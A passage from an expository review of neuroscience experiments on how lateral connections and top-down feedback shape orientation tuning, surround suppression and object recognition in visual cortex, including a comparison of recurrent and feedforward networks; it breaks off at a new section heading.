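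Lien and Scanziani then mapped each V1 neuron's thalamic input with small light and dark squares. The regions that responded to light and dark overlapped heavily and were almost round, but their centres lay about 5° apart. In seven of eight neurons, the direction of this offset predicted the preferred orientation to within 30°. As in Hubel and Wiesel's model, the spatial arrangement of thalamic inputs produces the tuning, but here it comes mainly from the offset between the two regions and hardly at all from a long row of inputs.

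Other measurements suggest that thalamic neurons contribute some tuning themselves. Li and colleagues found moderate tuning in the mouse thalamus. Sun, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Thalamus provides layer 4 of primary visual cortex with orientation- and direction-tuned inputs*, measured about 28,000 boutons, the swellings from which thalamic axons release transmitter, and found tuned signals arriving in layer 4. Individual thalamic neurons could be tuned without making the total charge tuned if those feeding one V1 neuron preferred different angles. Whether or not individual thalamic neurons are tuned, the silencing experiments count against the idea that layer 4 needs lateral connections to have any orientation tuning.

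### From broad voltages to narrow firing

The thalamic input has a half-width of 45°, but the neuron's spikes have a half-width of 20°. The simplest explanation for the narrowing is the firing threshold. Suppose a grating at an angle θ from the neuron's preferred orientation raises its voltage by 10 + 10 cos 2θ millivolts, and the neuron fires only if the rise exceeds 15 millivolts. The voltage then rises over a wide range of angles, but the neuron fires only within 30° of the preferred one.

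With a fixed threshold, tuning should widen as contrast rises. If a stronger contrast between the stripes doubles the voltage rise to 20 + 20 cos 2θ, the neuron fires within 52° of its preferred orientation. Real simple cells fire more at higher contrast, but the width of their tuning barely changes between 10 and 80% contrast. Adding the steady thalamic input widens the predicted tuning further, because that input also grows with contrast and raises the voltage at every angle.

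The feedforward model therefore also needs input from within the cortex. *Comparison Among Some Models of Orientation Selectivity* (Teich and Qian, 2006) describes a modified version that Troyer and colleagues proposed in 1998, in which each simple cell receives inhibition from cells with the opposite arrangement of light and dark regions. This inhibition increases with contrast and cancels the steady excitation, so the swing determines whether the cell fires. The tuning in this model comes from the thalamus, in line with the cooling results, but lateral inhibition keeps it narrow at high contrast. Cooling at a single high contrast could not test this role of lateral inhibition.

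Experiments that block inhibition suggest that it contributes to orientation tuning, but their results differ on how much. In work that Sompolinsky and Shapley review, drugs that blocked inhibition across a patch of cat V1 made most simple cells lose their tuning completely. But when Nelson and colleagues blocked inhibition inside single cells, those cells stayed tuned. Sompolinsky and Shapley suggest that the results can be reconciled because Nelson's group passed a constant current into each cell to keep its firing rate normal, and this current may have replaced the missing inhibition.

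Crook and colleagues used the inhibitory transmitter GABA to silence small sites 350 to 700 micrometres from the neuron they were recording. The neuron's tuning broadened when the silenced site preferred an orientation more than 45° from the neuron's own, and did not change when the two preferred similar orientations. This is direct evidence that lateral connections narrow the tuning of spikes in normal cortex. It is compatible with the cooling result because Crook's group counted spikes, while Ferster and colleagues measured voltage. Silencing one site also disturbs the balance among the sites still active, whereas cooling silences nearly all of them at once.

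### A model in which inhibition dominates

Shapley later helped to build a much more detailed model of V1, which suggests another way the cortex could sharpen tuning. McLaughlin, Shapley and Shelley (2003), in *Large-scale modeling of the primary visual cortex*, simulated one square millimetre of the input layer in a macaque monkey with 16,384 spiking neurons, three-quarters of them excitatory. About 20 thalamic neurons feed each cell and set its preferred angle. The lateral connections depend only on distance, not on whether two neurons share a preferred angle. Inhibition onto excitatory cells is much stronger than excitation, with a coupling of 9.4 compared with 0.8.

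In this model, the input from other cortical neurons stays roughly constant while the grating drifts, which gives the objection about the unmeasured steady part a possible mechanism. Constant inhibition could counteract the untuned part of the thalamic input, making the neuron fire over a narrower range of angles, without much changing how the swing varies with angle. Cooling would remove this sharpening, but the swing might still vary with angle in much the same way as before.

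Teich and Qian reply that a model dominated by inhibition wrongly predicts how silencing the cortex changes the size of the response. They simulated several of the competing models at the same level of detail and found that, in the inhibition-dominated model, the cortex's net effect on simple cells is to reduce the thalamic excitation at every angle. Silencing the cortex should then increase the response, as it does in the sharpening network in the table, but in cats the response shrank. Even after the correction for cold synapses, the normal response was two to five times as large as the thalamic part, which suggests that the cortex boosts simple cells at their preferred angle.

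The reply is strong evidence against this model as an account of cat simple cells, but the cat figures again describe only the swing, and the model represents monkeys. The mouse experiments can't measure the cortex's net effect either, because voltage clamp deliberately leaves out inhibition.

Teich and Qian also found a reason why recurrent models might be wrong about simple cells but right about other cells. When they made the recurrent excitation strong enough to produce realistic tuning, their model neurons stopped distinguishing light from dark regions and behaved like complex cells, V1 neurons that respond to a bar at the right angle wherever it falls in the receptive field. Ferster's group recorded only from simple cells when it silenced cortex, so its results leave open whether recurrence sharpens the tuning of complex cells. Teich and Qian's preferred model produces both simple and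 complex cells by combining recurrent excitation with inhibition from cells that have the opposite arrangement of light and dark regions. Ten years later, *Mechanisms of Orientation Selectivity in the Primary Visual Cortex* (Priebe, 2016) still treated the mechanism as under investigation.

### Cooling the opposite hemisphere

Cooling V1 silences a neuron's neighbours but also chills the neuron itself. Experimenters can avoid chilling the neuron by cooling visual cortex in the other hemisphere. Each hemisphere represents the opposite half of the visual field, and axons in the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the hemispheres, link the two maps along the vertical midline. These callosal axons resemble the lateral connections within one hemisphere, and many link neurons that prefer similar angles. Cooling one side cuts off this input to the other, where the thalamic input and the local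 lateral connections keep working. The method therefore tests what distant lateral input adds to an otherwise intact circuit.

Schmidt, Lomber and Innocenti (2010), in *Specificity of Neuronal Responses in Primary Visual Cortex Is Modulated by Interhemispheric Corticocortical Input*, used 16 anaesthetised ferrets. They cooled the border between area 17 (the ferret's V1) and area 18 (its V2) in the left hemisphere, using a cryoloop at about 2 °C. In eight animals, they filmed the right hemisphere with a camera that detects small changes in reflected light when cortex is active. In the other eight, they recorded with electrodes.

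The orientation signal in the images measures how strongly each point favours one angle over the others. During cooling, it fell by an average of 25.9% along the border, where callosal axons are dense, and it rose above its original level after the cortex warmed up. Further from the border, it fell by 17.3% in area 17 and 14.4% in area 18, but neither decrease was statistically significant. About three-quarters of the signal at the border remained without callosal input. If callosal input only amplified the signal, w would be about 0.26.

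Responses to vertical stripes fell most, and some points in the map that had preferred vertical came to prefer another angle. The callosal input therefore wasn't acting as a pure amplifier, because losing one would weaken the response to every angle by the same proportion. A general loss of signal can also distort maps of this kind, so Schmidt and colleagues compared the raw responses before most of the image processing, and responses to vertical still fell most. They suggest that callosal connections are stronger or more numerous between neurons that prefer vertical edges, which would fit a role in judging depth from the horizontal offset between the two eyes' images.

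## Cooling higher visual areas: what feedback does to early visual responses

The callosal experiments removed lateral input from the other side of the brain. Experimenters remove the feedback that V1 receives from later areas in its own hemisphere by silencing those areas or only their axons.

Most of these experiments measure surround suppression. A V1 neuron fires more as a patch of grating grows to fill its receptive field, then less as the patch grows beyond it. The stripes outside the receptive field can't drive the neuron by themselves, so their influence must reach it another way. The neuron's input from the thalamus may already be suppressed, or the suppression may come from lateral connections or feedback.

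Researchers suspected that feedback contributes to suppression in V1 because it travels faster and covers more of the visual field than lateral connections do. In *Integrated model of visual processing*, Bullier (2001) reports that a typical lateral axon in V1 conducts at about 0.33 metres per second, and that near the centre of gaze even a 6 mm axon spans only about 0.6° of the visual field. Feedback axons from V2 are about ten times faster, reach V1 in 1 or 2 milliseconds, and come from neurons with larger receptive fields. Bair, Cavanaugh and Movshon (2003) estimated that suppression crosses V1 at about 1 metre per second, which is too fast for most lateral axons.

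### Cooling MT

Hupé, Bullier and colleagues cooled MT and the cortex around it in anaesthetised monkeys, and recorded in V1, V2 and V3. They moved a light bar across a background of white and grey rectangles as wide as the bar. In the condition they called low salience, the bar was only slightly brighter than the background and was visible only when it moved.

The researchers compared the neurons' response to the bar moving over a still background with their response to the bar and background moving together. The moving background hardly drove the neurons by itself, but it reduced their response to the bar. Background suppression is that reduction as a percentage of the response to the bar.

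Cooling MT significantly changed the response to the bar at 40% of 168 recording sites, and 84% of those changes were decreases. The response therefore fell significantly at about 56 sites, a third of the total. Bullier reports a larger effect, in which 70% of the neurons lost an average of a third of their response when MT was cooled. This figure counts every neuron whose response fell at all, including many whose change was not statistically significant. Averaging only the neurons whose responses fell exaggerates the effect, because random variation alone would make some responses fall.

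The effect on background suppression was larger. In the 71 neurons that showed such suppression, cooling MT reduced it from 68% to 17% on average when the bar was faint. Suppose a neuron fires 50 spikes per second when only a faint bar moves. With 68% suppression, it fires 16 when the background moves too. Cooling MT reduces the response to the bar alone by about 40%, to 30 spikes per second, and with 17% suppression the neuron fires 25 when both move. Cooling therefore shrinks the difference between the responses with and without background motion from 34 spikes per second to 5, which makes the bar harder to detect. Bullier concluded that feedback from MT helps early visual areas separate a figure from its background.

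When the bar was easy to see, cooling MT reduced background suppression only slightly. Bullier's explanation is that MT is one of the few areas that respond strongly at low contrast, so a faint bar produces feedback mainly from MT and its neighbours. A clear bar also activates many other areas, and their feedback continues when MT is cold. If this redundancy explains the result, cooling several areas together should reduce the suppression for clear bars as well. Alternatively, a clear bar may drive the early areas so strongly through feedforward connections that feedback makes less difference. Cooling MT alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

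### How early feedback acts

The researchers pooled 51 neurons whose response to the bar had fallen significantly and aligned their responses at the moment each began to fire. The loss was already present in the first 10 milliseconds. If feedback had to wait for later areas to finish processing an image, it could affect only the later part of a V1 response.

A moving bar crosses the large receptive fields of MT neurons before it reaches the small one under study, so MT starts responding first, which makes the bar less than ideal for measuring timing. The researchers repeated the test with small flashed stimuli, which reach every area at the same moment, and again found no delay. The anatomy makes this plausible, since MT starts to respond at almost the same time as V1, and signals from V1 reach MT about as quickly as they reach V2.

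Because the bar started moving outside the receptive field, the experiment could also test whether feedback adds to a neuron's input or multiplies its response. If feedback added input, a neuron would receive some of it while the bar was still approaching, and cooling MT would lower the neuron's firing during that time. In a few neurons with enough spontaneous firing to show such a loss, cooling did not change their firing until the bar entered the receptive field, when it immediately reduced the response. Feedback from MT therefore seems to amplify a response that other inputs have started.

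Cooling MT removes its steady background activity as well as its response to the stimulus, and that background activity could have kept V1 more responsive before the stimulus appeared. An effect in the first 10 milliseconds could therefore occur before any signal about the stimulus has travelled to MT and back. The unchanged spontaneous firing is evidence against this explanation, but it was measured in only a few neurons.

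### The disagreement over V2

*The role of feedback connections in shaping the responses of visual cortical neurons* (2001) compares the effects on V1 of silencing V2 and cooling MT. In anaesthetised monkeys, silencing V2 with drugs lowered V1 responses to stimuli in the receptive field, as cooling MT had done, but left surround suppression unchanged. V2 sends V1 dense feedback, so silencing it might have been expected to have at least as much effect as cooling MT. The paper concludes that feedback boosts the response to the centre and combines with lateral connections to produce surround suppression.

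In awake monkeys, by contrast, Nassi, Lomber and Born (2013) reported in *Corticocortical Feedback Contributes to Surround Suppression in V1 of the Alert Primate* that cooling V2 and V3 together weakened surround suppression in V1. In a 2014 reanalysis of the 64 units, Nassi and colleagues measured suppression as 1 − (response to a large grating) / (peak response), which is 0 without suppression and 1 when a large grating silences the neuron.

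| High-contrast gratings | V2 and V3 warm | V2 and V3 cold |
|---|---|---|
| Peak response (spikes per second) | 54 | 59 |
| Response to large gratings (spikes per second) | 12 | 19 |
| Suppression index | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The change in peak response was not statistically significant, but the other two changes were. Even so, about nine-tenths of the suppression remained, which Nassi and colleagues attribute to lateral connections within V1 and to areas that stayed warm, such as MT.

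At low contrast, the index fell only from 0.71 to 0.68, which was not significant. Cooling MT had its largest effect with faint stimuli, so the two experiments show opposite trends. The stimuli differed, but both trends would make sense if silencing an area has the largest effect when the stimulus strongly activates that area.

### The normalization model

Nassi and colleagues wanted to know which part of the suppression depends on feedback. They used the normalization model, in which a neuron's driving input is divided by the combined activity of a surrounding pool of neurons. For a grating of diameter x, the response is

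R(x) = R₀ + D(x) / (1 + N(x))

where R₀ is the spontaneous firing rate, D is the drive and N is the activity of the pool. The drive has a strength k and a width w, and the pool has a strength K and a larger width W:

D(x) = k[w · erf(x/2w)]²  and  N(x) = K[W · erf(x/2W)]²

The function erf starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the drive D and the pool's activity N both grow with the grating and then level off. D levels off first because the drive is narrower. As the grating expands further, only N continues to rise, so the response falls.

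Cooling reduced the average width of the pool, W, from 1.96° to 1.72°. Under the formula, this would affect responses to large gratings but have little effect on responses to small ones. When x is small, W · erf(x/2W) is close to 0.56x whatever the value of W, so the change in width alters N by less than 1% for a grating half a degree across. For a very large grating, N approaches KW², so it falls by 23%, since (1.72/1.96)² is 0.77, and the response above the spontaneous rate rises by up to 30%.

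The median strength of the pool, K, fell from 12.9 to 8.0 during cooling, but the values varied so much between units that the difference was not significant. With the average widths above, a real fall of that size would raise the response to a half-degree grating by almost a quarter. But when Nassi and colleagues tested small gratings separately in 36 units, the average maximum response was 52 spikes per second whether V2 and V3 were warm or cold. This supports their view that feedback extends the pool without strengthening it.

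The model fits provide weaker support. With every parameter free to change during cooling, the model explained 90% of the variance. Holding the width of the pool constant reduced this to 82%, while holding any other single parameter constant reduced it to 86 or 87%. The model used eight parameters to describe 12 to 18 measurements per unit. Nassi and colleagues assumed normalization and did not test it against other explanations of surround suppression.

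They also found that cooling V2 and V3 often made V1 neurons slightly more responsive to the angle perpendicular to their preferred one, though the preferred angle did not change. Feedback may therefore do some of the sharpening of orientation tuning that lateral connections do in the recurrent models.

### Silencing only the axons from V2

*Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex* (Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues, 2018) avoided most of the indirect effects of cooling V2. The researchers gave V2 neurons in three anaesthetised marmosets a light-driven pump that suppresses their activity and spreads along their axons into V1. They then shone a laser on V1 while shielding V2, which silenced only the ends of the feedback axons.

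The laser changed the responses of 41 of 67 neurons, and the researchers analysed the receptive fields of 33. Three things happened on average:

- The diameter of the receptive field, defined as the grating size that gave the largest response, grew by 56%.
- Responses to gratings that just filled the original receptive field fell by 32%.
- Suppression from the near surround almost disappeared, with the index falling from 0.21 to 0.006. Suppression from the far surround stayed at 0.58.

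The 56% figure probably overestimates the typical effect. For each neuron, Nurminen and colleagues used the laser intensity that changed the receptive field most, and the position of a peak is sensitive to noise. They also fitted smooth curves to the responses and measured the diameter at 95% of the peak, which increased by about 17%, from 1.15° to 1.34°. Another analysis showed that noise could not account for the growth as a whole.

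Nurminen and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to show that feedback helps set the size of V1 receptive fields. But the 2014 reanalysis of the cooling experiment had applied the same 95% definition to fitted curves and found that the average diameter rose from 0.46° to 0.51°, about 11%. The increase was statistically significant, though Nassi and colleagues treated it as minor. Measured the same way, the two experiments' results differ much less than the 56% figure suggests. Small eye movements in the awake monkeys may also have blurred the measurements.

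Long light pulses can strengthen transmission at axon endings that contain this pump, rather than silence it. To check for this, the researchers analysed only the first 200 milliseconds of each response, when the pump reliably suppresses transmission, and found similar results. They also limited the laser's power to a range that had proved safe in cortex without the pump, because laser heat alone can change firing.

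### How excitatory feedback can suppress

Feedback axons are excitatory, but they can suppress a V1 neuron by exciting the inhibitory neurons around it, so removing feedback need not lower every response. Nurminen and colleagues used a network model in which these inhibitory neurons are hard to activate but respond strongly once active.

A made-up example shows how this changes the receptive field. Suppose the inhibitory neurons start to fire when their input reaches 10 units, and each degree of grating supplies 5 units through lateral connections and 5 through feedback. Inhibition then starts when the grating is 1° across. If the laser halves the feedback, each degree supplies only 7.5 units, and inhibition starts at 1.33°. The V1 neuron then adds up excitation over a wider area before suppression begins, so its receptive field grows. The neuron also loses some of its own excitatory feedback,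 so it fires less to a small grating.

When Nurminen and colleagues halved the feedback in their model, receptive fields grew by 20% and near-surround suppression fell by 70%. The corresponding figures in the marmosets were 44% (comparing average diameters) and 95%. The model therefore reproduces the direction of the main effects but underestimates their size. It also doesn't reproduce the weaker responses to gratings of every size seen in 36% of neurons, and its far-surround suppression is too weak. Nurminen and colleagues think the model needs feedback from several areas and more than one type of inhibitory neuron.

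A normalization model fitted the marmoset data better than a model in which the surround subtracts from the response. Narrowing the normalization pool explained the weaker suppression but not the larger receptive fields, and no other change to a single parameter explained all the effects. The conclusion that feedback sets only the width of the pool therefore does not hold for these data. Several pairs of parameter changes fitted about equally well, so the fits don't determine what feedback does.

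### Why the experiments disagree

| Silenced | Animals | Response inside the receptive field | Surround suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT, by cooling | anaesthetised monkeys | weaker | almost gone for faint bars, slightly weaker for clear ones |
| V2, with drugs | anaesthetised monkeys | weaker | unchanged |
| V2 and V3, by cooling | awake monkeys | unchanged on average | weaker |
| V2 axons in V1, with light | anaesthetised marmosets | weaker | near surround almost gone, far surround unchanged |

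Anaesthesia may explain some of the conflicting results. In *Activity in Lateral Visual Areas Contributes to Surround Suppression in Awake Mouse V1* (2019), Vangeneugden, van Beest and colleagues inhibited the areas beside V1, including one that may correspond to V2 in primates. Surround suppression in V1 became weaker in awake mice but not in anaesthetised ones. However, the MT and marmoset experiments both found a loss of suppression under anaesthesia. Anaesthesia may reduce the contribution of feedback in some preparations, but it can't explain the whole conflict.

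Stimulus size better explains why silencing V2 with drugs had no effect on suppression. Feedback from V3 and MT reaches the most distant parts of the surround, but feedback from V2 does not. Comparing a small stimulus with a very large one may therefore show no change when only V2 is silenced. The marmoset experiment supports this because the same group of neurons lost suppression with medium gratings but not with the largest. In the awake monkeys, which had lost feedback from V3 as well as V2, the effect was also strongest for gratings two to eight times the size of the receptive field centre.

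The amount of silencing may also matter. Nurminen and colleagues compared a weaker and a stronger laser in 14 neurons. The stronger light reduced the average response in 11 of them and enlarged the receptive field in 10. If drugs silenced V2 more thoroughly than the laser silenced V2's axons, V1 might lose so much excitation that it responded less to stimuli of every size. If the percentage loss were the same at every size, the suppression index would not change.

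The dose account is harder to reconcile with the cooling experiment. Nassi and colleagues report that cooling stopped nearly all visual responses in the relevant part of V2 and V3, yet V1 responded to small gratings as strongly as before. Under the dose account, this response should have fallen. The account could still be right if cooling left more activity than they thought, since they took the cortex below 20 °C and some neurons can still fire at that temperature. A proper test would have to vary the amount of silencing in awake animals and use gratings of every size.

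Indirect routes are also hard to rule out. V1 sends feedback to the thalamus, and *Dual parallel stream-specific and generalized effects of corticogeniculate feedback on LGN neurons* reports that suppressing this feedback weakened surround suppression in one class of thalamic neurons. The test used only ten neurons in one monkey. If the effect is real, anything that changes V1 can change the signals V1 receives from the thalamus. Silencing only the axons from V2 removes the routes through V4 and MT at the first step, but it doesn't break the loop between V1 and the thalamus.

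V2 can influence V1 directly. Siu, Balsor and colleagues (2021), in *A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex*, used a virus to trace connections in macaques and found that V1 neurons that project to V2 also receive synapses from V2. These neurons can pass the effects of a change in feedback on to V2, and from there to later areas. The effects of feedback can also spread within V1. In the marmosets, receptive fields grew even in the middle layer, which axons from V2 avoid, so neurons in other layers must have relayed the effect. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports a related complication in monkeys, where using light to suppress a small group of V1 neurons had mixed effects on neurons that the light did not target.

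### Direction and orientation in cats

Surround suppression concerns how strongly a neuron responds, but feedback might also affect which stimuli it responds to. *The Role of Feedback in Shaping Neural Representations in Cat Visual Cortex* (2002) tested this by cooling the main motion-processing region of the cat's parietal cortex and measuring responses in area 18, an early visual area that receives its feedback. In area 18, neurons that prefer the same orientation or direction of movement lie close together, forming maps. The researchers imaged these maps and recorded with electrodes while the cats saw moving gratings or fields of dots.

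Cooling weakened the signal in both the orientation map and the direction map. The orientation map kept its basic structure, but the direction map's overall layout almost disappeared. The researchers suggest that strongly direction-selective neurons stopped firing and that less selective ones changed their preferred direction. They concluded that feedback contributes heavily to direction selectivity, which most researchers had attributed to feedforward and lateral connections.

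A general weakening of responses could produce part of this difference. A map whose signal is ten times the noise would still be visible after losing half its signal, but one whose signal is only twice the noise might not. A direction map depends on the difference between responses to opposite movements, which may be small even before cooling. The electrode recordings make weakening a less likely explanation for the whole effect, because they can detect a change in an individual neuron's preference.

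Orientation tuning was also relatively robust in other cat experiments. *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing* describes work in which silencing a small part of area 18 increased some responses in area 17 (the cat's V1) and decreased others, but most neurons kept the same width of orientation tuning. This fits the evidence from cooling V1 itself that thalamic input already carries much of the tuning.

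Direction selectivity seems to depend on feedback from shape areas as well as motion areas. Huang, Wang and Dreher (2017), in *Silencing "Top-Down" Cortical Signals Affects Spike-Responses of Neurons*, cooled a region at the back of the temporal lobe that processes shape. They recorded from 28 neurons in area 19, which probably corresponds to V3 in primates. Direction selectivity changed substantially in 12 neurons, and the size of the peak response changed in ten. The preferred speed rose in seven of the 19 neurons tested for it. Preferred orientation or the width of orientation tuning changed substantially in only four of 15 neurons.

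When the preferred speed rose, direction selectivity often increased too. Feedback from the shape-processing region may therefore restrain direction selectivity, which feedback from the motion region supports. The samples were small, but the results make it unlikely that every later area simply amplifies the early area's existing activity. Spontaneous firing fell in only two of the 28 neurons, so the feedback mostly changed responses to stimuli, as in the MT experiments.

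### Attention, figures and expectation

In the experiment that cooled V2 and V3, the monkeys only had to look at a central cross, so they were probably attending to the cross rather than to the receptive fields under study. Nassi and colleagues predicted that feedback might show an excitatory effect if the monkeys attended to those receptive fields.

Debes and Dragoi (2023), in *Suppressing feedback signals to visual cortex abolishes attentional modulation*, tested feedback during an attention task. As in the marmoset study, they used light to silence axon endings in V1, but these axons came from V4 rather than V2 or V3. Silencing them weakened single neurons' responses and made groups of neurons encode the stimulus less accurately. The effects were mainly in the upper layers of V1, but also appeared in V4.

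A weaker response during silencing does not by itself link feedback to attention. Suppose a neuron normally fires 24 spikes per second to an attended stimulus and 20 to the same stimulus when the monkey attends elsewhere. If silencing lowers these rates to 18 and 15, feedback affects responses in general, but attention still raises them by 20%. If both rates become 18, attention no longer has an effect. Debes and Dragoi report the second result, a loss of attentional modulation. This shows that attention's effect on V1 needs V4 feedback in this task, but not where the decision to attend to one place comes from.

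Xin, Yan and Li (2025) conclude in *A central and unified role of corticocortical feedback in parsing visual scenes* that several kinds of figure–ground perception need feedback, and that this feedback carries separate facilitating and inhibiting signals. Cooling MT had already suggested this combination, because it weakened both the response to a faint bar and the suppression from the moving background.

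Stimulating feedback neurons suggests one way the same pathway could both raise and lower responses. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application to brain–machine interfaces* describes an experiment by Fişek and colleagues, who activated neurons in the area of the mouse brain that may correspond to V2. V1 neurons whose receptive fields overlapped those of the activated neurons were suppressed, while V1 neurons with slightly offset receptive fields were excited. Cooling a whole area removes both influences, so the effect on each neuron depends on which influence was stronger for the stimulus. This may be one reason responses so often rise in some neurons and fall in others.

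Feedback may also give V1 information about what usually comes next. In *Global context rapidly shapes sensory responses in V1* (2026), the basic sequence was a stimulus A shown four times, followed by a different stimulus, B. V1's response to B was not enhanced when B came at its predictable place, even though B differed from A. V1 responded much more strongly when a new stimulus replaced B, or when B appeared unpredictably. These effects required feedback from the anterior cingulate area, a region of frontal cortex.

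A simple comparison between expected and actual stimuli would also produce a stronger response when a fifth A replaced B, but the response was strongly suppressed, probably because V1 had adapted to the repeated stimulus. The researchers interpret the feedback as carrying predictions about the sequence. Silencing supports the weaker claim that V1 needs the cingulate area to respond more strongly to a surprise. The area could supply the prediction, or it could make V1 more excitable after another part of the brain has detected the change. Nurminen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which silencing the cingulate cortex of mice lowered V1 responses without changing surround suppression, so a general effect on excitability is a realistic alternative.

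## Object recognition: silencing prefrontal cortex and removing feedback from artificial networks

Feedback changes how V1 neurons fire, but an animal might still recognise objects without it. Monkeys and people can identify an object they have seen for only a tenth of a second. This suggests that a single feedforward sweep from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT) might be enough. The pattern of activity across IT neurons reveals which object is in view. By the late 2010s, feedforward convolutional networks trained to classify photographs were also the best available predictors of how these neurons respond.

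### Images that take longer to recognise

Kar et al. (2019) tried to refute this idea in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream*. They looked for images that monkeys recognise easily but a feedforward network does not. Two monkeys and 88 people saw 1,320 images of ten kinds of object for 100 milliseconds each, then chose between the object they had seen and one of the other nine. AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network, did the same task. The researchers scored each image with d′, a measure of discrimination that is 0 for guessing. On 266 "challenge" images, the monkeys' score was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's. On 149 "control" images, the two scores were within 0.4 of each other.

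The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys. For every 10-millisecond slice of the response, they trained a simple classifier to identify the object from the activity. The classifier's accuracy first equalled the monkeys' at a median of 115 milliseconds after the image appeared for control images and 145 milliseconds for challenge images.

IT neurons began responding to both kinds of image at almost the same time, as did V4 neurons, so the delay was not caused by the signal reaching IT late. When the researchers equalised contrast and other simple properties across the two sets, a gap of about 24 milliseconds remained. The gap was about 28 milliseconds when the monkeys looked at the images without having to choose.

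AlexNet also predicted the early part of the IT response much better than the late part. It accounted for 44% of the explainable variance between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% by the time the monkeys' brains had solved many of the challenge images. One would expect this if the early response is mostly feedforward and something AlexNet lacks then reshapes it.

### Why a delay is only indirect evidence

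Kar et al. cite an estimate that successive visual areas are 10 to 15 milliseconds apart, so 30 milliseconds is enough time for at least two more stages of processing. In that time, the signals may have gone back to V4 and forward again, or they may have taken a longer feedforward route into IT. Some V4 neurons that carry the useful details of a difficult image may also fire late, even if V4 as a whole starts on time. Any of these would make the object's identity readable from IT activity later, without delaying IT's first spikes.

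A second experiment in the same study tried to interrupt recurrence by showing a scrambled pattern, or mask, immediately after the image. The mask hurt performance more on challenge images than on control images. When the image lasted 67 milliseconds, d′ was 0.81 lower for challenge images, but at 267 milliseconds the difference disappeared. The mask is itself an image and sends its own feedforward signals, which would also interfere with a slow feedforward route. Researchers often assume instead that a mask spares the feedforward sweep and disrupts what follows.

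Even if recurrence causes the delay, the loop could be in any of several places. Kar et al. list connections within IT; feedback from IT to V4, V2 and V1; input to IT from the prefrontal and perirhinal cortices; and loops through structures below the cortex. They call for experiments that silence each of these separately, and their timings predict that silencing should impair recognition of the images that IT solves late.

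### Silencing ventrolateral prefrontal cortex

The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (vlPFC), on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, was a natural candidate for the source of feedback to V4. *Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects in primate prefrontal and visual cortex* reported on monkeys that had to discriminate shapes, some partly hidden. Neurons in vlPFC responded more strongly to the partly hidden shapes, and V4 neurons to the fully visible ones. Many V4 neurons had two peaks in their response. The second peak came after vlPFC neurons had begun to fire, and it distinguished the partly hidden shapes better than the first. A model in which vlPFC sends feedback to V4 reproduced this pattern, but the evidence for feedback was again based on timing.

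Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, used muscimol to inactivate parts of vlPFC while monkeys performed object discrimination tasks, and recorded from IT at the same time. The IT population code became worse in its late phase, more than 150 milliseconds after the image appeared. The monkeys also recognised the late-solved images less accurately, to a degree that matched the neural loss. Both the IT activity and the monkeys' choices came to resemble those of feedforward models more closely.

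The recordings in IT make the behavioural result informative. The prefrontal cortex contributes to decisions and short-term memory, so a monkey with part of it silenced might see the object well and still choose badly. If that were the explanation, the code in IT should have stayed intact.

The timing of the loss also helps rule out a general drop in excitability or alertness, which should have affected the early response too. In the MT experiment, where feedback did seem to affect the responsiveness of early areas, the loss was present in the first 10 milliseconds. The late-solved images may still depend on a weaker signal, so that any disturbance would impair their recognition first. This is less likely because Kar et al. had compared challenge images with control images on which the monkeys performed about equally well. But monkeys can recognize two images equally accurately even if a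 disturbance would impair recognition of one more than the other.

Muscimol silences all output from the affected neurons, so the missing signal could have reached IT directly or, as the model of hidden shapes would suggest, through V4. The experimenters inactivated only parts of vlPFC, so the whole region may contribute more than they detected.

The experiment shows that IT depends on vlPFC, but the two form a loop only if vlPFC also depends on IT. If vlPFC received all its visual information by another path, its signal to IT would be part of a longer feedforward route. Kar et al. treat the prefrontal cortex as downstream of IT, so a loop is the natural reading. Silencing IT while recording in vlPFC would test whether vlPFC depends on IT.

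### Unrolling a recurrent network

There is a mathematical reason why neither good performance nor a delay can settle whether a system is recurrent. Suppose a group of units receives an image x through feedforward weights W and its own previous activity through lateral weights U. A function f converts each unit's summed input into its output. Starting from silence, three steps give

h₁ = f(Wx)

h₂ = f(Wx + Uh₁)

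h₃ = f(Wx + Uh₂) = f(Wx + U f(Wx + U f(Wx)))

In a feedforward network with three layers, a₁, a₂ and a₃, the first layer can compute f(Wx), the second f(Wx + Ua₁), and the third f(Wx + Ua₂). Each layer receives the image through its own copy of W, and each layer after the first receives the previous layer's output through its own copy of U. The equations are identical, so a₃ equals h₃ for every image. This construction is called unrolling, and it works for any fixed number of steps T. Feedback between areas can be unrolled in the same way, by copying the whole hierarchy once for each step. A feedback connection then becomes a forward connection from a late stage in one copy to an early stage in the next.

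Suppose there is one unit with W = 1, U = 0.5 and an input of 2, and f leaves positive numbers unchanged. The recurrent unit outputs 2, 3 and 3.5 over its first three steps, and the three feedforward layers output the same values in order. With more steps or layers, the output approaches 4, which is the value h/(1 − w) from the amplifier formula for V1.

For any recurrent network that runs for a fixed time, some feedforward network gives the same answer to every image, including the same mistakes. Signals take longer to cross its extra layers, so it could also produce the same delay. The network comparisons in Kar et al. are largely consistent with this. Three networks with eight layers each failed on between 202 and 266 images that the monkeys could solve. Four feedforward networks with more than 20 layers failed on between 81 and 121, and they explained 5.8 percentage points more of the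 variance in late IT responses. CORnet, a recurrent network with only four areas, also predicted the late responses better than the eight-layer networks did. Its first passes fitted the early IT response best, and its later passes fitted the late response.

Kar et al. suggest that engineers who stack more layers are partly approximating what the cortex does with loops. A loop reuses the same neurons and connections at every step, while stacked layers need a new set for each. This economy makes recurrence a plausible design for a brain, but we can't tell the two designs apart by their fit to IT.

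Cutting a connection can distinguish the recurrent unit from the unrolled network. The recurrent unit uses the same physical connection, U, at every step, so removing it keeps the output at 2 throughout. The unrolled network has two separate copies of U. Removing the first lowers the middle layer to 2 and the last to 3, while removing the second lowers only the last layer, to 2. In any feedforward network, changing a late layer cannot affect an earlier one. Silencing therefore tests how a system is wired, which cannot be determined from its answers alone.

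### Removing feedback before or after training

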